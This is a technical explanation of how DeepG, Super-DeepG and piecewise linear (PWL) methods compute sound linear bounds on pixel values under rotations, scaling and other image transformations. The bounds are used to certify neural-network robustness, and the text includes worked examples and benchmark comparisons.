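$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(G(\kappa_i)-(w^{\top}\kappa_i+b)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\top}\kappa_i+b\le G(\kappa_i)\ \text{ for }i=1,\dots,N.$$

This is a linear program because the objective and all constraints are linear in the unknowns $w$ and $b$. Unlike the programs that exact verifiers solve, it has no integer variables. It is also small, with two unknowns for a rotation and only six for a combination of shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness. But each pixel needs one program for its lower bound and another for its upper bound, so an MNIST image requires 1,568 programs for each piece of the range.

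The pixel (5, 1) of the rotated MNIST digit shows how this works. Balunović and colleagues split the range from 0 to 90° in two and bound the pixel on the first half, from 0 to π/4, or about 0.785 radians. Their five samples are the ones listed earlier, at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, with pixel values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the lower line

$$1.07-0.90\,\varphi,$$

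which passes exactly through the first and last samples and runs below the other three by 0.08, 0.21 and 0.17. The paper doesn't print the upper line, but the same calculation gives 1.02 − 0.25φ, which passes through the samples at 0.2 and 0.4. The two lines are about 0.2 apart on average. An interval would have to be at least 0.54 wide to contain the five values.

The lower line is not yet sound. The samples cover only the angles from 0.1 to 0.7, so they don't constrain the line outside that range. At φ = 0 the line equals 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value of 1.

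### Step 2: bounding the violation between samples

Let $w'$ and $b'$ be the coefficients from step 1. The function

$$f(\kappa)=w'^{\top}\kappa+b'-G(\kappa)$$

is the height of the line above the curve. It is positive wherever the line violates the constraint, and DeepG needs an upper limit on its maximum over the whole range. Evaluating $f$ at more points can't provide one, since the function might rise between any two of them. A limit on its slope rules out large rises.

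A function of one parameter is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $L$, its Lipschitz constant, such that

$$|f(\kappa)-f(\kappa_0)|\le L\,|\kappa-\kappa_0|\quad\text{for all }\kappa,\kappa_0\text{ in the range.}$$

A single evaluation at $\kappa_0$ then bounds the function everywhere else, and the bound gets looser with distance from $\kappa_0$. With several parameters, each has its own Lipschitz constant, and their contributions to the bound add up. Lipschitz optimisation uses such bounds to search for a maximum.

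Balunović and colleagues state that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, and Batten and colleagues prove it. The inverse transformation, the interpolation and the line are each Lipschitz continuous, so their combination is too. The change in $f$ between two parameter values is the integral of its slope, and the kinks, where $f$ has no slope, are too few to affect the integral. The steepest slope at the remaining points therefore serves as $L$. This argument requires a curve without jumps, which bilinear interpolation provides.

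DeepG applies this to boxes of parameters. Let $h_l$ and $h_u$ be the lower and upper corners of a box, and let $|\nabla_h f|$ be a list of limits on the slope of $f$ in each direction, valid anywhere in the box. Then every κ in the box satisfies

$$f(\kappa)\le f\!\left(\frac{h_l+h_u}{2}\right)+\frac12\,|\nabla_h f|^{\top}(h_u-h_l).$$

With one parameter, this is the value at the midpoint plus half the width times the steepest slope.

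The limit is poor for a wide box and improves as the box shrinks, so DeepG uses branch-and-bound. It keeps a queue of boxes, sorted by their upper limits, along with the largest value of $f$ found at any centre so far, $f_{\max}$. The search goes as follows:

1. Put the whole range in the queue as a single box, and set $f_{\max}$ to the value at its centre.
2. Take out the box with the highest upper limit and split it into smaller boxes.
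3. Evaluate $f$ at the centre of each new box, and raise $f_{\max}$ if one of these values exceeds it.
4. Compute an upper limit for each new box, and return the box to the queue only if the limit exceeds $f_{\max}+\varepsilon$.
5. Stop when no remaining box has an upper limit above $f_{\max}+\varepsilon$.

The user chooses the tolerance ε. When the procedure ends, the true maximum lies between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}+\varepsilon$. Cohen and colleagues identify the procedure as DOO, a known algorithm that converges to the exact optimum if it runs long enough. Its bounds are valid at every stage.

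According to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, DeepGO and GeoRobust use Lipschitz procedures to analyse the network itself. DeepG instead searches over one pixel at a time, before the network is involved, and a pixel's slope is much easier to bound than the network's.

#### Where the slope limit comes from

The slope of $f$ combines the slope of the line with that of the pixel curve. By the chain rule, the latter depends on how fast brightness changes across the original image and how fast the source point moves. For a transformation with one parameter, the supplement to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* writes this out as

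$$L=|w'|+\sup\left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial u}\right|\sup\left|\frac{\partial u}{\partial\kappa}\right|+\sup\left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}\right|\sup\left|\frac{\partial v}{\partial\kappa}\right|,$$

where $I$ is the interpolated brightness at the source point $(u,v)$ and "sup" means the largest value over the range.

For the pixel (5, 1), the source point is (5 cos φ + sin φ, −5 sin φ + cos φ). Between 0 and π/4, it moves horizontally by at most 2.83 units per radian and vertically by at most 5.10. Neighbouring pixels in this example are two units apart and differ in brightness by at most 1, so the interpolated value changes by at most ½ per unit in either direction. Together with the line's slope of 0.90, this gives

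$$L=0.90+\tfrac12\cdot2.83+\tfrac12\cdot5.10\approx4.9.$$

DeepG itself gets the slope limit by automatic differentiation, the technique used to compute gradients when training a neural network, which applies the chain rule backwards through the steps of a computation. DeepG represents each quantity as an interval that covers its values over the whole box, so the result contains every slope in the box. If the source point may lie in several interpolation cells, Batten and colleagues compute the brightness gradient separately for each cell and take the smallest interval that contains all of them, which they describe as mirroring DeepG's procedure. Such a limit uses the actual pixel values, so it is often much lower than the rough figure above. For instance, the pixel curve's slope is exactly zero where the source point crosses an evenly black area.

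This again uses interval arithmetic, which made the operation-by-operation bounds too loose, but here the looseness only adds running time. An overestimated slope makes the upper limits too high, so DeepG has to split more boxes before it can stop. When it does stop, the limit on the violation is still within ε of the true value, so the final line is just as precise.

An underestimated slope would be far worse, because the search could discard a box that contains the true maximum and return an unsound line without warning. To guard against this, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* includes parameter values that the code of Batten and colleagues omitted when looking for the steepest slope. It also compares its formulas with slopes measured on densely sampled pixel curves.

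#### How many boxes the search needs

We can roughly estimate the work involved for ε = 0.02, the value in the paper's example, using the rough slope limit of 4.9. The first box covers the whole range. At its centre, near 0.39 radians, the line is about 0.2 below the curve, so $f$ is about −0.2. The upper limit on $f$ is then −0.2 + 0.39 × 4.9, or about 1.7, which is useless because the true maximum is at most 0.1.

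A box narrower than 2ε/$L$ never needs another split, since its upper limit exceeds its centre value by less than ε. That width is about 0.47° here, so covering all 45° with such boxes would take 96. Boxes this narrow are needed only where the line comes close to its largest violation, and most can be much wider. For example, once the search has found a violation of 0.08, a box centred near 0.4 radians can be about 7° wide and still have an upper limit below 0.10.

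Extra parameters make the search harder. At a resolution of about a hundred boxes per parameter, two parameters would need ten thousand boxes and five would need ten billion. DeepG uses two devices to avoid this:

- If the slope in some direction has the same sign throughout a box, the maximum must lie on one side of the box. DeepG then replaces the box with that side, which has one dimension fewer. This always works for brightness, because the pixel value rises by exactly as much as the brightness parameter and the slope of $f$ in that direction is constant.
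- Standard methods split a box along its longest edge. DeepG multiplies the length of each edge by the slope limit in that direction and splits where the product is greatest, since that is where the uncertainty is greatest.

There is also some freedom in the upper limit itself. The supplement to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* evaluates the two ends of an interval instead of its midpoint. The function can't rise above $f(\kappa_1)+L(\kappa-\kappa_1)$ or above $f(\kappa_2)+L(\kappa_2-\kappa)$, and averaging these two limits gives

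$$f(\kappa)\le\tfrac12\bigl[f(\kappa_1)+f(\kappa_2)+L(\kappa_2-\kappa_1)\bigr].$$

The slope term is the same as in the midpoint formula, so which limit is tighter depends on whether $f$ at the midpoint is lower than the average of its values at the ends.

### Step 3: shifting the line

Let $v$ be the largest violation that the search found. DeepG leaves the slope alone and lowers the line by $v+\varepsilon$:

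$$w=w',\qquad b=b'-v-\varepsilon.$$

Since no violation exceeds $v+\varepsilon$, the new line lies below the curve for every κ in the range. In the example, the search finds a violation of 0.08. Adding the tolerance of 0.02 gives a shift of 0.10, and the sound lower limit is

$$0.97-0.90\,\varphi.$$

DeepG raises the upper line in the same way.

The shift lowers the line at every angle, including those where it was already low enough. At 0.1 and 0.7 radians, where the original line touched the curve, the new one is 0.10 below the curve. Part of this loss comes from having only five samples. With samples near both ends of the range, the linear program would have returned a lower line before the shift, possibly with a better slope.

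Step 3 can turn any line into a valid bound by shifting it, but shifting cannot correct a poor slope. Step 1 therefore fits the line first, which Cohen and colleagues found in their experiments makes the final bounds considerably more precise.

### What more samples can and cannot achieve

Balunović and colleagues prove that their bounds approach the best linear ones as the number of samples grows. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,b)$ for the average gap between the curve and a lower line, and let $(w^*,b^*)$ be the sound line with the smallest gap. Their Theorem 1 is that for every δ > 0 there is a number $N_\delta$ such that, with high probability,

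$$|\mathcal{L}(w,b)-\mathcal{L}(w^*,b^*)|<\delta+\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever }N>N_\delta.$$

The same holds for the upper line. "With high probability" applies only to how close the line is to the best one. Unlucky samples can produce a loose line, but steps 2 and 3 make the line sound for any samples, so the certificate remains deterministic. The theorem gives no value for $N_\delta$, so the number of samples needed in practice has to be found by experiment.

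The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the best line is close to the pixel value. In the example, any sound lower line is at most 0.98 at an angle of 0.1 and at most 0.44 at 0.7. At 0.4, halfway between them, the line is therefore at most 0.71, the average of those two limits. The pixel value there is 0.92, so every sound lower line is at least 0.21 below it, no matter how many samples are used or how small the tolerance is.

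For some curves, no pair of lines has a smaller average gap than the constant interval [0, 1]. Suppose a thin pen stroke sweeps across a pixel, so that the pixel is black (0) at both ends of the range and white (1) in the middle. A lower line must be at most 0 at both ends, so it is also at most 0 at the centre. An upper line must be at least 1 there. The gap at the centre, which for two lines is also the average gap, is therefore at least 1. Tighter bounds require either a narrower range, in which the curve is closer to straight, or more than one line on each side.

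The best line for a pixel also may not be the best one for certifying the network. The objective weights every angle equally and does not depend on the network, so the line may be loose at the angle where the network's margin is smallest. But because the bounds do not depend on the network, the certifier can reuse them for any network that takes the same image.

### Certified rates compared with intervals

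Balunović and colleagues ran the larger comparison with intervals on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset and counted only those the network classified correctly. The networks were convolutional, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. For each experiment, they trained a network on images altered by the transformation being tested and on adversarial pixel noise. Training this way makes certification considerably easier.

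DeepPoly was the verifier throughout. A random attack, which tried 100 transformed versions of each image, gives a limit on how many images any sound method could certify:

| Data | Transformation | Fooled by attack | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
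| MNIST | Shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation ±10°, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.01 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling ±3%, rotation ±3°, shearing ±2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |
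| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 54.4% |

DeepG has a large advantage for every transformation in the table. The sample is too small for differences of a few percentage points to mean much, but all of these gaps are larger than that.

The share of images left undecided, meaning neither certified nor successfully attacked, varies widely between tasks. For CIFAR-10 rotations, the network classified 74 of the 100 images correctly. DeepG certified 65 of these and the attack fooled the network on 8, which leaves one undecided. For MNIST rotations, 12 of 98 images were undecided. When Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on this task with pieces of 1° instead of 6°, they certified all 98. The network was therefore robust on all of them, and DeepG had originally failed on 12 because its bounds were too loose over the wider pieces.

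The verifier also causes some of the undecided cases. Batten and colleagues combined linear bounds of the same kind with constant limits on each pixel and gave both to an exact verifier. The certified rate for combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.2% to 65.0%. One line on each side of the curve can therefore achieve higher rates than those published for DeepG.

### Samples, tolerance and running time

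In a separate experiment, Balunović and colleagues varied the number of samples and the tolerance for rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%. The gap in this table is the average distance between the lower and upper limits, and the time is for computing the bounds:

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average gap | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
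| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 with the same 100 samples raises the certified rate by more than 40 percentage points and takes only a tenth of a second longer. After that, using 100 times as many samples and a tolerance 1,000 times smaller adds only 1.7 points and takes 38 times as long. The gap levels off near 0.005, which is probably close to the gap of the best possible lines for this range.

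(In the first row, the average gap is smaller than the tolerance, so the program can't be shifting every line by the full ε. According to the paper's description, the search returns the largest remaining upper limit, which may be much lower for a pixel that hardly changes.)

Even 100 samples may be more than a one-parameter transformation needs. For MNIST rotations split into 6° pieces, Cohen and colleagues saw no major improvement beyond 10 samples. With 0.5° pieces, the certified rate was the same for every number of samples they tried. They used Super-DeepG, but its first step finds the same line as DeepG's linear program.

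Narrower pieces take more time, however, because DeepG repeats all three steps for every pixel on every piece. In the 2026 reruns, certifying an MNIST image against rotations of up to 30° took 48 seconds with pieces of 6° and 211 seconds with pieces of 1°. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image against rotations of up to 10° took 40 minutes with pieces of 1°. These times include the verifier, and Cohen and colleagues say that their processor and software setup made DeepG slower than in the original paper. They attribute much of the running time to the separate linear programs and to the search, which must finish one round of splitting before it can choose the next box. Neither suits a graphics processor, so Super-DeepG replaces both with formulas it can evaluate for all pixels at once.

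## The same bound in closed form on a GPU

Like DeepG, Super-DeepG fits lines to samples and then shifts them until they are sound. Cohen and colleagues replaced only DeepG's two iterative procedures, the linear program and the branch-and-bound search.

### Fitting the line without a linear program

For one pixel and a transformation with a single parameter, Super-DeepG samples $P$ parameter values $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_P$ and computes the corresponding pixel values $g_1,\dots,g_P$. As in DeepG, the lower line $w\kappa+b$ must not rise above any sample, and the best such line has the smallest average gap to the samples.

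The best line touches at least one sample. If it ran strictly below all of them, with a smallest gap of $\delta$, then raising it by $\delta/2$ would keep it below every sample and shrink the average gap by $\delta/2$, so it would not be the best line.

It is therefore enough to find the best line through each sample in turn and keep the best of the results. A line through sample $p$ has only its slope left to choose, because $b=g_p-w\kappa_p$. It stays at or below another sample $k$ if

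$$g_p+w(\kappa_k-\kappa_p)\le g_k.$$

Dividing by $\kappa_k-\kappa_p$ turns this into an upper limit on $w$ if sample $k$ lies to the right of $p$. If it lies to the left, the divisor is negative and the result is a lower limit. Together, the other samples allow the slopes

$$\max_{k:\,\kappa_k<\kappa_p}\frac{g_k-g_p}{\kappa_k-\kappa_p}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\min_{k:\,\kappa_k>\kappa_p}\frac{g_k-g_p}{\kappa_k-\kappa_p}.$$

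If the left side is larger than the right, no line through sample $p$ stays below the others, and $p$ drops out.

To see which end of the range is best, let $\bar\kappa$ and $\bar g$ be the averages of the sampled parameters and pixel values. The average gap is $\bar g-(w\bar\kappa+b)$, so the best line is the highest one at $\bar\kappa$. A line through sample $p$ has height $g_p+w(\bar\kappa-\kappa_p)$ there. This height increases with $w$ if $p$ lies to the left of $\bar\kappa$, so the largest allowed slope is best, and decreases with $w$ if $p$ lies to the right, so the smallest is best.

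The formula that Cohen and colleagues print, their Equation 16, has these two cases the other way round. The five samples from DeepG's worked example, whose average angle is 0.38, show that this must be a slip. For an upper line the inequalities are reversed, and the best line is the lowest one at 0.38:

| Sample angle | Pixel value | Slopes allowed for a lower line | Slopes allowed for an upper line | Lowest height of an upper line at 0.38 |
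|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.90 or less | −0.10 or more | 0.952 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | none | −0.25 to −0.10 | 0.925 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | none | −1.30 to −0.25 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | none | −1.75 to −1.30 | 0.946 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | −0.90 or more | −1.75 or less | 1.000 |

The sample at 0.1 lies to the left of the average, so its lower line has the largest allowed slope, −0.90, which is the smallest of the four slopes from that sample to the samples on its right. The lower line for the sample at 0.7 has the smallest allowed slope, which is also −0.90. Both samples give the line 1.07 − 0.90κ, which Balunović and colleagues obtained from their linear program. For the upper line, the samples at 0.2 and 0.4 tie for the lowest height and give 1.02 − 0.25κ.

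The printed rule would take the slope for the sample at 0.1 from samples to its left and the slope for the sample at 0.7 from samples to its right, but no such samples exist. The three samples in between allow no lower line, so the rule would return nothing. The mistake is probably only in the paper, since a program that followed the printed rule could hardly match DeepG's certified rates.

The chosen slope always lies at an end of the allowed range, so the line also touches a second sample. If a string were pulled tight beneath the samples, the best lower line would be its straight segment at $\bar\kappa$, extended in both directions.

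This method needs only the slopes between pairs of samples. Ten samples give 45 slopes per pixel, or 35,280 for an MNIST image. The same slopes are used for both the lower and upper lines, and a GPU can compute all of them at once.

### One pass instead of a search

Let $r(\kappa)$ be the height of the curve above the lower line, which is negative wherever the line is too high. Instead of splitting boxes one after another, Super-DeepG cuts the range, of width $W$, into $N$ equal sub-intervals from the start. With $m_i$ as the midpoint of the $i$-th sub-interval and $L$ as a Lipschitz constant of $r$, every κ in the range satisfies

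$$r(\kappa)\;\ge\;\min_i r(m_i)-\frac{L\,W}{2N}.$$

This is DeepG's midpoint bound, applied to every sub-interval at once. Super-DeepG adds the right-hand side, which is zero or negative, to the line's intercept. The resulting line is sound for any $N$. A small $N$ only means that the line ends up lower than it has to be, by at most $LW/2N$. To keep this loss within DeepG's tolerance ε, Super-DeepG needs

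$$N\ge\frac{L\,W}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For the pixel in the worked example, the fixed grid uses all 96 narrow boxes, while DeepG's search could use fewer, wider ones. The grid requires more arithmetic, but all of it can run in parallel.

The grids in the experiments are much finer. Cohen and colleagues used the largest Lipschitz constant they observed for any pixel of the test images, which was 29 for MNIST rotations. With 1° pieces and a tolerance of 0.001, this gave 247 sub-intervals per piece. They seem to have rounded 1° to 0.017 radians, since the exact width would require 254. A rotation range of ±30° has 60 such pieces, so the correction evaluates the pixel curves of one MNIST image at about 11.6 million points.

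Because the steepest pixel determines $N$, nearly all other pixels get a tighter correction than the tolerance requires. Super-DeepG tightens the correction further by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each sub-interval, so sub-intervals where the pixel hardly changes add almost no margin.

For MNIST rotations, increasing $N$ from 250 to 25,000 sub-intervals raised the certified rate only marginally and took longer. With pieces of 1°, the margin at $N=250$ is already at most 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so using a hundred times as many sub-intervals can't raise any line by more than that.

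As in DeepG, the line is sound only if the Lipschitz constant is valid. Super-DeepG takes its Lipschitz constants from Batten and colleagues' code. The April 2026 errata to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* report that the constant in that code omits a term, the slope of the fitted line. In the worked example, this term makes up 0.90 of the 4.9.

The omission would often be harmless. Where the line and the curve both rise or both fall, their slopes partly cancel in $r$, and the curve's steepest slope alone is a sufficient limit. But a pixel curve can fall steeply in one place while its line rises, and there the two slopes add up. Cohen and colleagues do not say whether their copy of the code includes the missing term, so anyone who relies on the certificates should check the code.

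### The transformation as a single layer

Super-DeepG uses auto_LiRPA's mechanism for adding operations that the library does not already support. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, a user writes the operation, wraps it in a network module, and supplies a class that computes its bounds. In Super-DeepG, the operation is the image transformation, and the class contains the fitting and the correction.

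The user puts this operation in front of the classifier as its first layer. The combined network then takes the transformation parameter as input, restricted to an interval such as [2°, 3°]. auto_LiRPA bounds the class scores with CROWN or CROWN-IBP, a variant that uses intervals for part of the computation. This layer needs only one pair of linear bounds per output pixel, whereas Semantify-NN's rotation layer needs linear bounds for every interpolation weight.

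### How much faster, and why

Cohen and colleagues ran both tools on the same networks, which Balunović and colleagues had trained, and on the first 100 test images of each dataset. They chose $N$ so that the corrections would be at least as precise as DeepG's. Times are in seconds per image and include the verifier:

| Task | Correct without transformation | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG | Time with 10 samples |
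|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30°, pieces of 1° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, rotation ±30°, pieces of 6° | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48.38 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, scaling ±2%, one piece | 100% | 98% | 99% | 4.25 | 0.16 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, shearing ±2%, one piece | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4.30 | 0.16 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10°, pieces of 1° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 | 1.90 |
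| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, pieces of 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2%, pieces of 2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Super-DeepG never certifies fewer images than DeepG. The only sizeable difference is for scaling on CIFAR-10, where it certifies six more images out of 100. The paper does not explain this gap. The tolerance was already 0.001 in that test, so the new correction can hardly have tightened the lines much. The difference in verifiers is a likelier cause, because DeepG passes its bounds to ERAN, an older toolbox, and Super-DeepG uses auto_LiRPA.

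The speed-ups range from about 27-fold, for scaling and shearing on MNIST, where DeepG took only four seconds, to 526-fold, in the first row. Part of the gain comes from hardware. DeepG ran on a 20-core Intel processor from 2014, because its code has no GPU support, while Super-DeepG ran on a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU. The size of the hardware's share is unknown without a run of Super-DeepG on the same processor. But DeepG's procedures could not have made good use of a GPU, so some of that share is also due to the new formulas.

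*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* gives a rough idea of how much parallel search can help without a GPU. It keeps the branch-and-bound search but runs it for many pixels at once on a laptop processor with 20 threads. For the same number of search steps, computing the bounds for 2D rotations took 53% to 85% less time than with the code of Batten and colleagues, which is roughly two to seven times as fast.

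Faster bounds also save a smaller share of the total time as the network grows. When Balunović and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons against rotations of up to 2°, DeepG took about 25 seconds per image to compute the bounds, and the verifier took 528. Computing the bounds instantly would have cut the total by less than 5%.

### Why ten samples are enough

Most of the first runs used 1,000 samples per piece. When Cohen and colleagues repeated them with 10, the certified rate stayed the same in every test and the runs were 2.5 to 9 times as fast. They observe that a few samples produce nearly the same lines as many.

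The picture of the string suggests why. The two samples that the line touches determine it, and the line only has to stay below the others. If the pixel curve bulges upwards, those two are the outermost samples, and adding samples between them doesn't change the line. If the curve sags, the line touches it near the middle, where adding samples moves the points of contact only slightly. The correction removes any remaining error by shifting the line a little.

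More samples help to cover the ends of a piece. Ten random samples leave about an eleventh of the width uncovered at each end, on average. For a piece of 0.5°, that is less than 0.05°, and a pixel with the Lipschitz constant of 29 can drift from its line by only about 0.02 over that distance. For a piece of 6°, the drift could be about 0.28, so extra samples would be most likely to help with wide pieces. Even for these, 10 samples were enough, presumably because few pixels are that steep.

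### Two or more parameters

With $d$ parameters, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane with $d$ slopes and one intercept. A linear program with $d+1$ unknowns has a best solution at a corner, where $d+1$ of its constraints hold with equality, so some best plane passes through $d+1$ samples. These samples must determine the plane uniquely. For a shift in two directions, this means three samples that don't all lie on one line in the parameter space.

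Super-DeepG goes through all such groups of samples. For each group it solves a system of $d$ linear equations for the slopes, computes the intercept, and discards the plane if it rises above any sample. (Taken literally, the paper's condition would also exclude planes that touch a sample, which would leave none.) Of the remaining planes it keeps the one with the smallest average gap. The matrix of the linear system depends only on the sampled parameters, so its inverse can be reused for every pixel. Ten samples contain 120 groups of three, but 1,000 samples contain 166 million, so with several parameters the method needs the number of samples to be small.

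To compute the correction, Super-DeepG divides each parameter's range into $N$ parts and evaluates $r$ at the centre of every resulting cell. The margin is the sum of $L_iW_i/2N$ over all parameters, where $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant for parameter $i$ and $W_i$ is the width of its range.

This works well for two parameters. For MNIST shifts of up to one pixel in both directions, split into pieces of 0.2 pixels, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% of the images. DeepG took 461 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG took 1.34 seconds.

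But the grid has $N^d$ cells. At 247 parts per parameter, five parameters require more than 900 billion cells for each piece, too many even for a GPU. DeepG's search has shortcuts that let it skip most cells, but the one-pass correction has no equivalent. Cohen and colleagues write that compositions of transformations fit the same framework, but they report no results for any. The slower search may still be more practical for the combinations of four and five parameters that Balunović and colleagues certified in 2019.

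## Piecewise linear bounds

DeepG and Super-DeepG both bound each pixel's curve with one line below and one above. Where the curve bends sharply, even the best pair of lines leaves a wide gap. Cutting the parameter range into pieces narrows the gap, but the verifier must then run once per piece. Batten and colleagues keep the range whole and put several lines on each side of the curve. Later papers call their method PWL, for "piecewise linear".

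### Why every line must hold everywhere

For a pixel curve $G(\kappa)$, PWL uses $q$ lower lines and $q$ upper lines:

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q}\bigl(\underline w_j^{\top}\kappa+\underline b_j\bigr)\;\le\;G(\kappa)\;\le\;\min_{j=1,\dots,q}\bigl(\overline w_j^{\top}\kappa+\overline b_j\bigr)\quad\text{for every allowed }\kappa.$$

At any given κ, only the highest lower line and the lowest upper line matter. With $q=1$, the bounds are the same as DeepG's, and if the slopes are also zero, they form an interval.

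Each lower line must stay on or below the curve over the whole parameter range, and each upper line on or above it, even where another line is tighter. Every line therefore applies across the whole range, and the resulting set contains each pair of a parameter value and a pixel brightness where the brightness is on or above every lower line and on or below every upper line. These conditions are linear inequalities, so any weighted average of two pairs in the set also satisfies them, which makes the set convex. The same argument works for all pixels together, since they share the same κ.

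Convexity matters because a solver for linear or mixed-integer programs can use linear inequalities directly. If each line had to hold only on its own part of the range, the bounds could follow the curve more closely, but the set would generally not be convex. The solver would then need extra binary variables to encode which part contains κ.

### What more lines can achieve

As the number of lines grows, the best lower bound approaches the highest convex function that stays below the curve, which has the shape of a string pulled tight beneath it. DeepG extends one straight segment of this string in both directions, whereas PWL can use all of them if it has enough lines. The best upper bound likewise approaches the shape of a string pulled tight over the curve. The two strings enclose the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it.

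The shape of the curve determines how close two lines come to this limit. For the thin pen stroke that sweeps across a pixel, one lower and one upper line leave an average gap of at least 1. A second upper line cuts this to ½, because the two upper lines can form a tent that rises from 0 to 1 in the middle of the range and falls back to 0.

Now suppose five strokes cross the pixel at even intervals, the first a tenth of the way through the range and the last at nine tenths. The upper bound must stay at 1 or above between the first stroke and the last, since no convex set can follow the dips in between. The smallest possible average gaps are:

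| Curve | One upper line | Two upper lines | Any number of upper lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stroke | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five strokes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Even the 0.95 requires a split near the first or last stroke. A split in the middle would give two flat lines and no improvement. Batten and colleagues describe the same effect, in which the slopes of the two pieces become increasingly similar on curves with many large fluctuations. PWL therefore does best on a curve that rises and falls with a single sharp corner.

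They also compared the area between PWL's bounds with the area between single-line bounds on real images, averaged over all pixels, using two pieces and a tolerance of 0.01. The two methods are almost equal for very small transformations, because the curves are nearly straight. For rotation, PWL's relative advantage grows up to 15°. For scaling, it peaks at a magnification of 1.25 and then shrinks as the curves become more complicated. Shearing and translation behave similarly to scaling.

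The hull also bounds each pixel separately, so it allows more images than the convex hull of the whole reachable set. For example, two pixels with identical curves are equally bright in every rotated image, but PWL allows one to be at its upper bound while the other is at its lower bound at the same angle.

### Fitting the lines

Like DeepG, PWL first fits its lines to $N$ samples. With several lines on each side, this fit is no longer a single linear program, because the line that determines the bound at a given sample depends on all the lines, which are still unknown.

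PWL avoids this difficulty by splitting the range into parts $\mathcal B_1,\dots,\mathcal B_q$ beforehand and fitting one line for each. The lower line for part $j$ solves

$$\min_{w_j,\,b_j}\;\frac1N\sum_{\kappa_i\in\mathcal B_j}\bigl(G(\kappa_i)-(w_j^{\top}\kappa_i+b_j)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j^{\top}\kappa_i+b_j\le G(\kappa_i)\ \text{ for }i=1,\dots,N.$$

The sum includes only the samples in part $j$, so the line fits closely there, but the constraints include all $N$ samples because the line has to be a valid bound over the whole range.

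By Proposition 1, no choice of parts gives this shortcut a smaller total gap than fitting all the lines at once, but some choice gives exactly the same gap. This is because the jointly optimal lines divide the range into parts according to which line is highest at each point. If the shortcut happened to start from those parts, its separate linear programs would recover the optimal lines.

Finding that split is infeasible in practice, so Batten and colleagues use a rule of thumb for two pieces. They first fit a single lower line and a single upper line. They then split the upper bound using the sample furthest above the lower line, and the lower bound using the sample furthest below the upper line.

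The pixel (5, 1) of the rotated MNIST digit shows why this is sensible. Of its five samples, the one at 0.4 radians lies furthest above the single lower line, and the curve has its kink almost exactly there. The linear programs for the samples on either side of this point return the upper lines

$$1.02-0.25\,\varphi\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.665-1.75\,\varphi.$$

The first line is the upper bound that DeepG would use for the whole range. The bound switches to the second line at 0.43 radians, where the two cross, and follows the steep drop in brightness after the kink. Between the outermost samples, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds falls from 0.21 to 0.12.

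More lines would hardly improve on this, because the convex hull of the five samples has an average height of 0.115. A second lower line would not help at all, since the curve bulges upwards and the lower edge of the hull is already a single straight segment from the first sample to the last.

### Checking and shifting

PWL then bounds the largest violation with a branch-and-bound search and shifts the lines, as DeepG does. DeepG takes only the most promising box from its queue at each step, whereas PWL halves every interval that is not yet within the tolerance and samples the violation at four evenly spaced points in each.

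Each line needs checking only where it determines the bound, up to the point where it crosses its neighbour. These stretches add up to the original range, so Batten and colleagues can check a piecewise bound in about the same time as a single line.

All lines on one side must then move by the same amount, which is the largest violation on any of them plus the tolerance. If each line moved by its own violation, their crossing point would shift, and one of the lines could determine the bound at angles where the search had never checked it.

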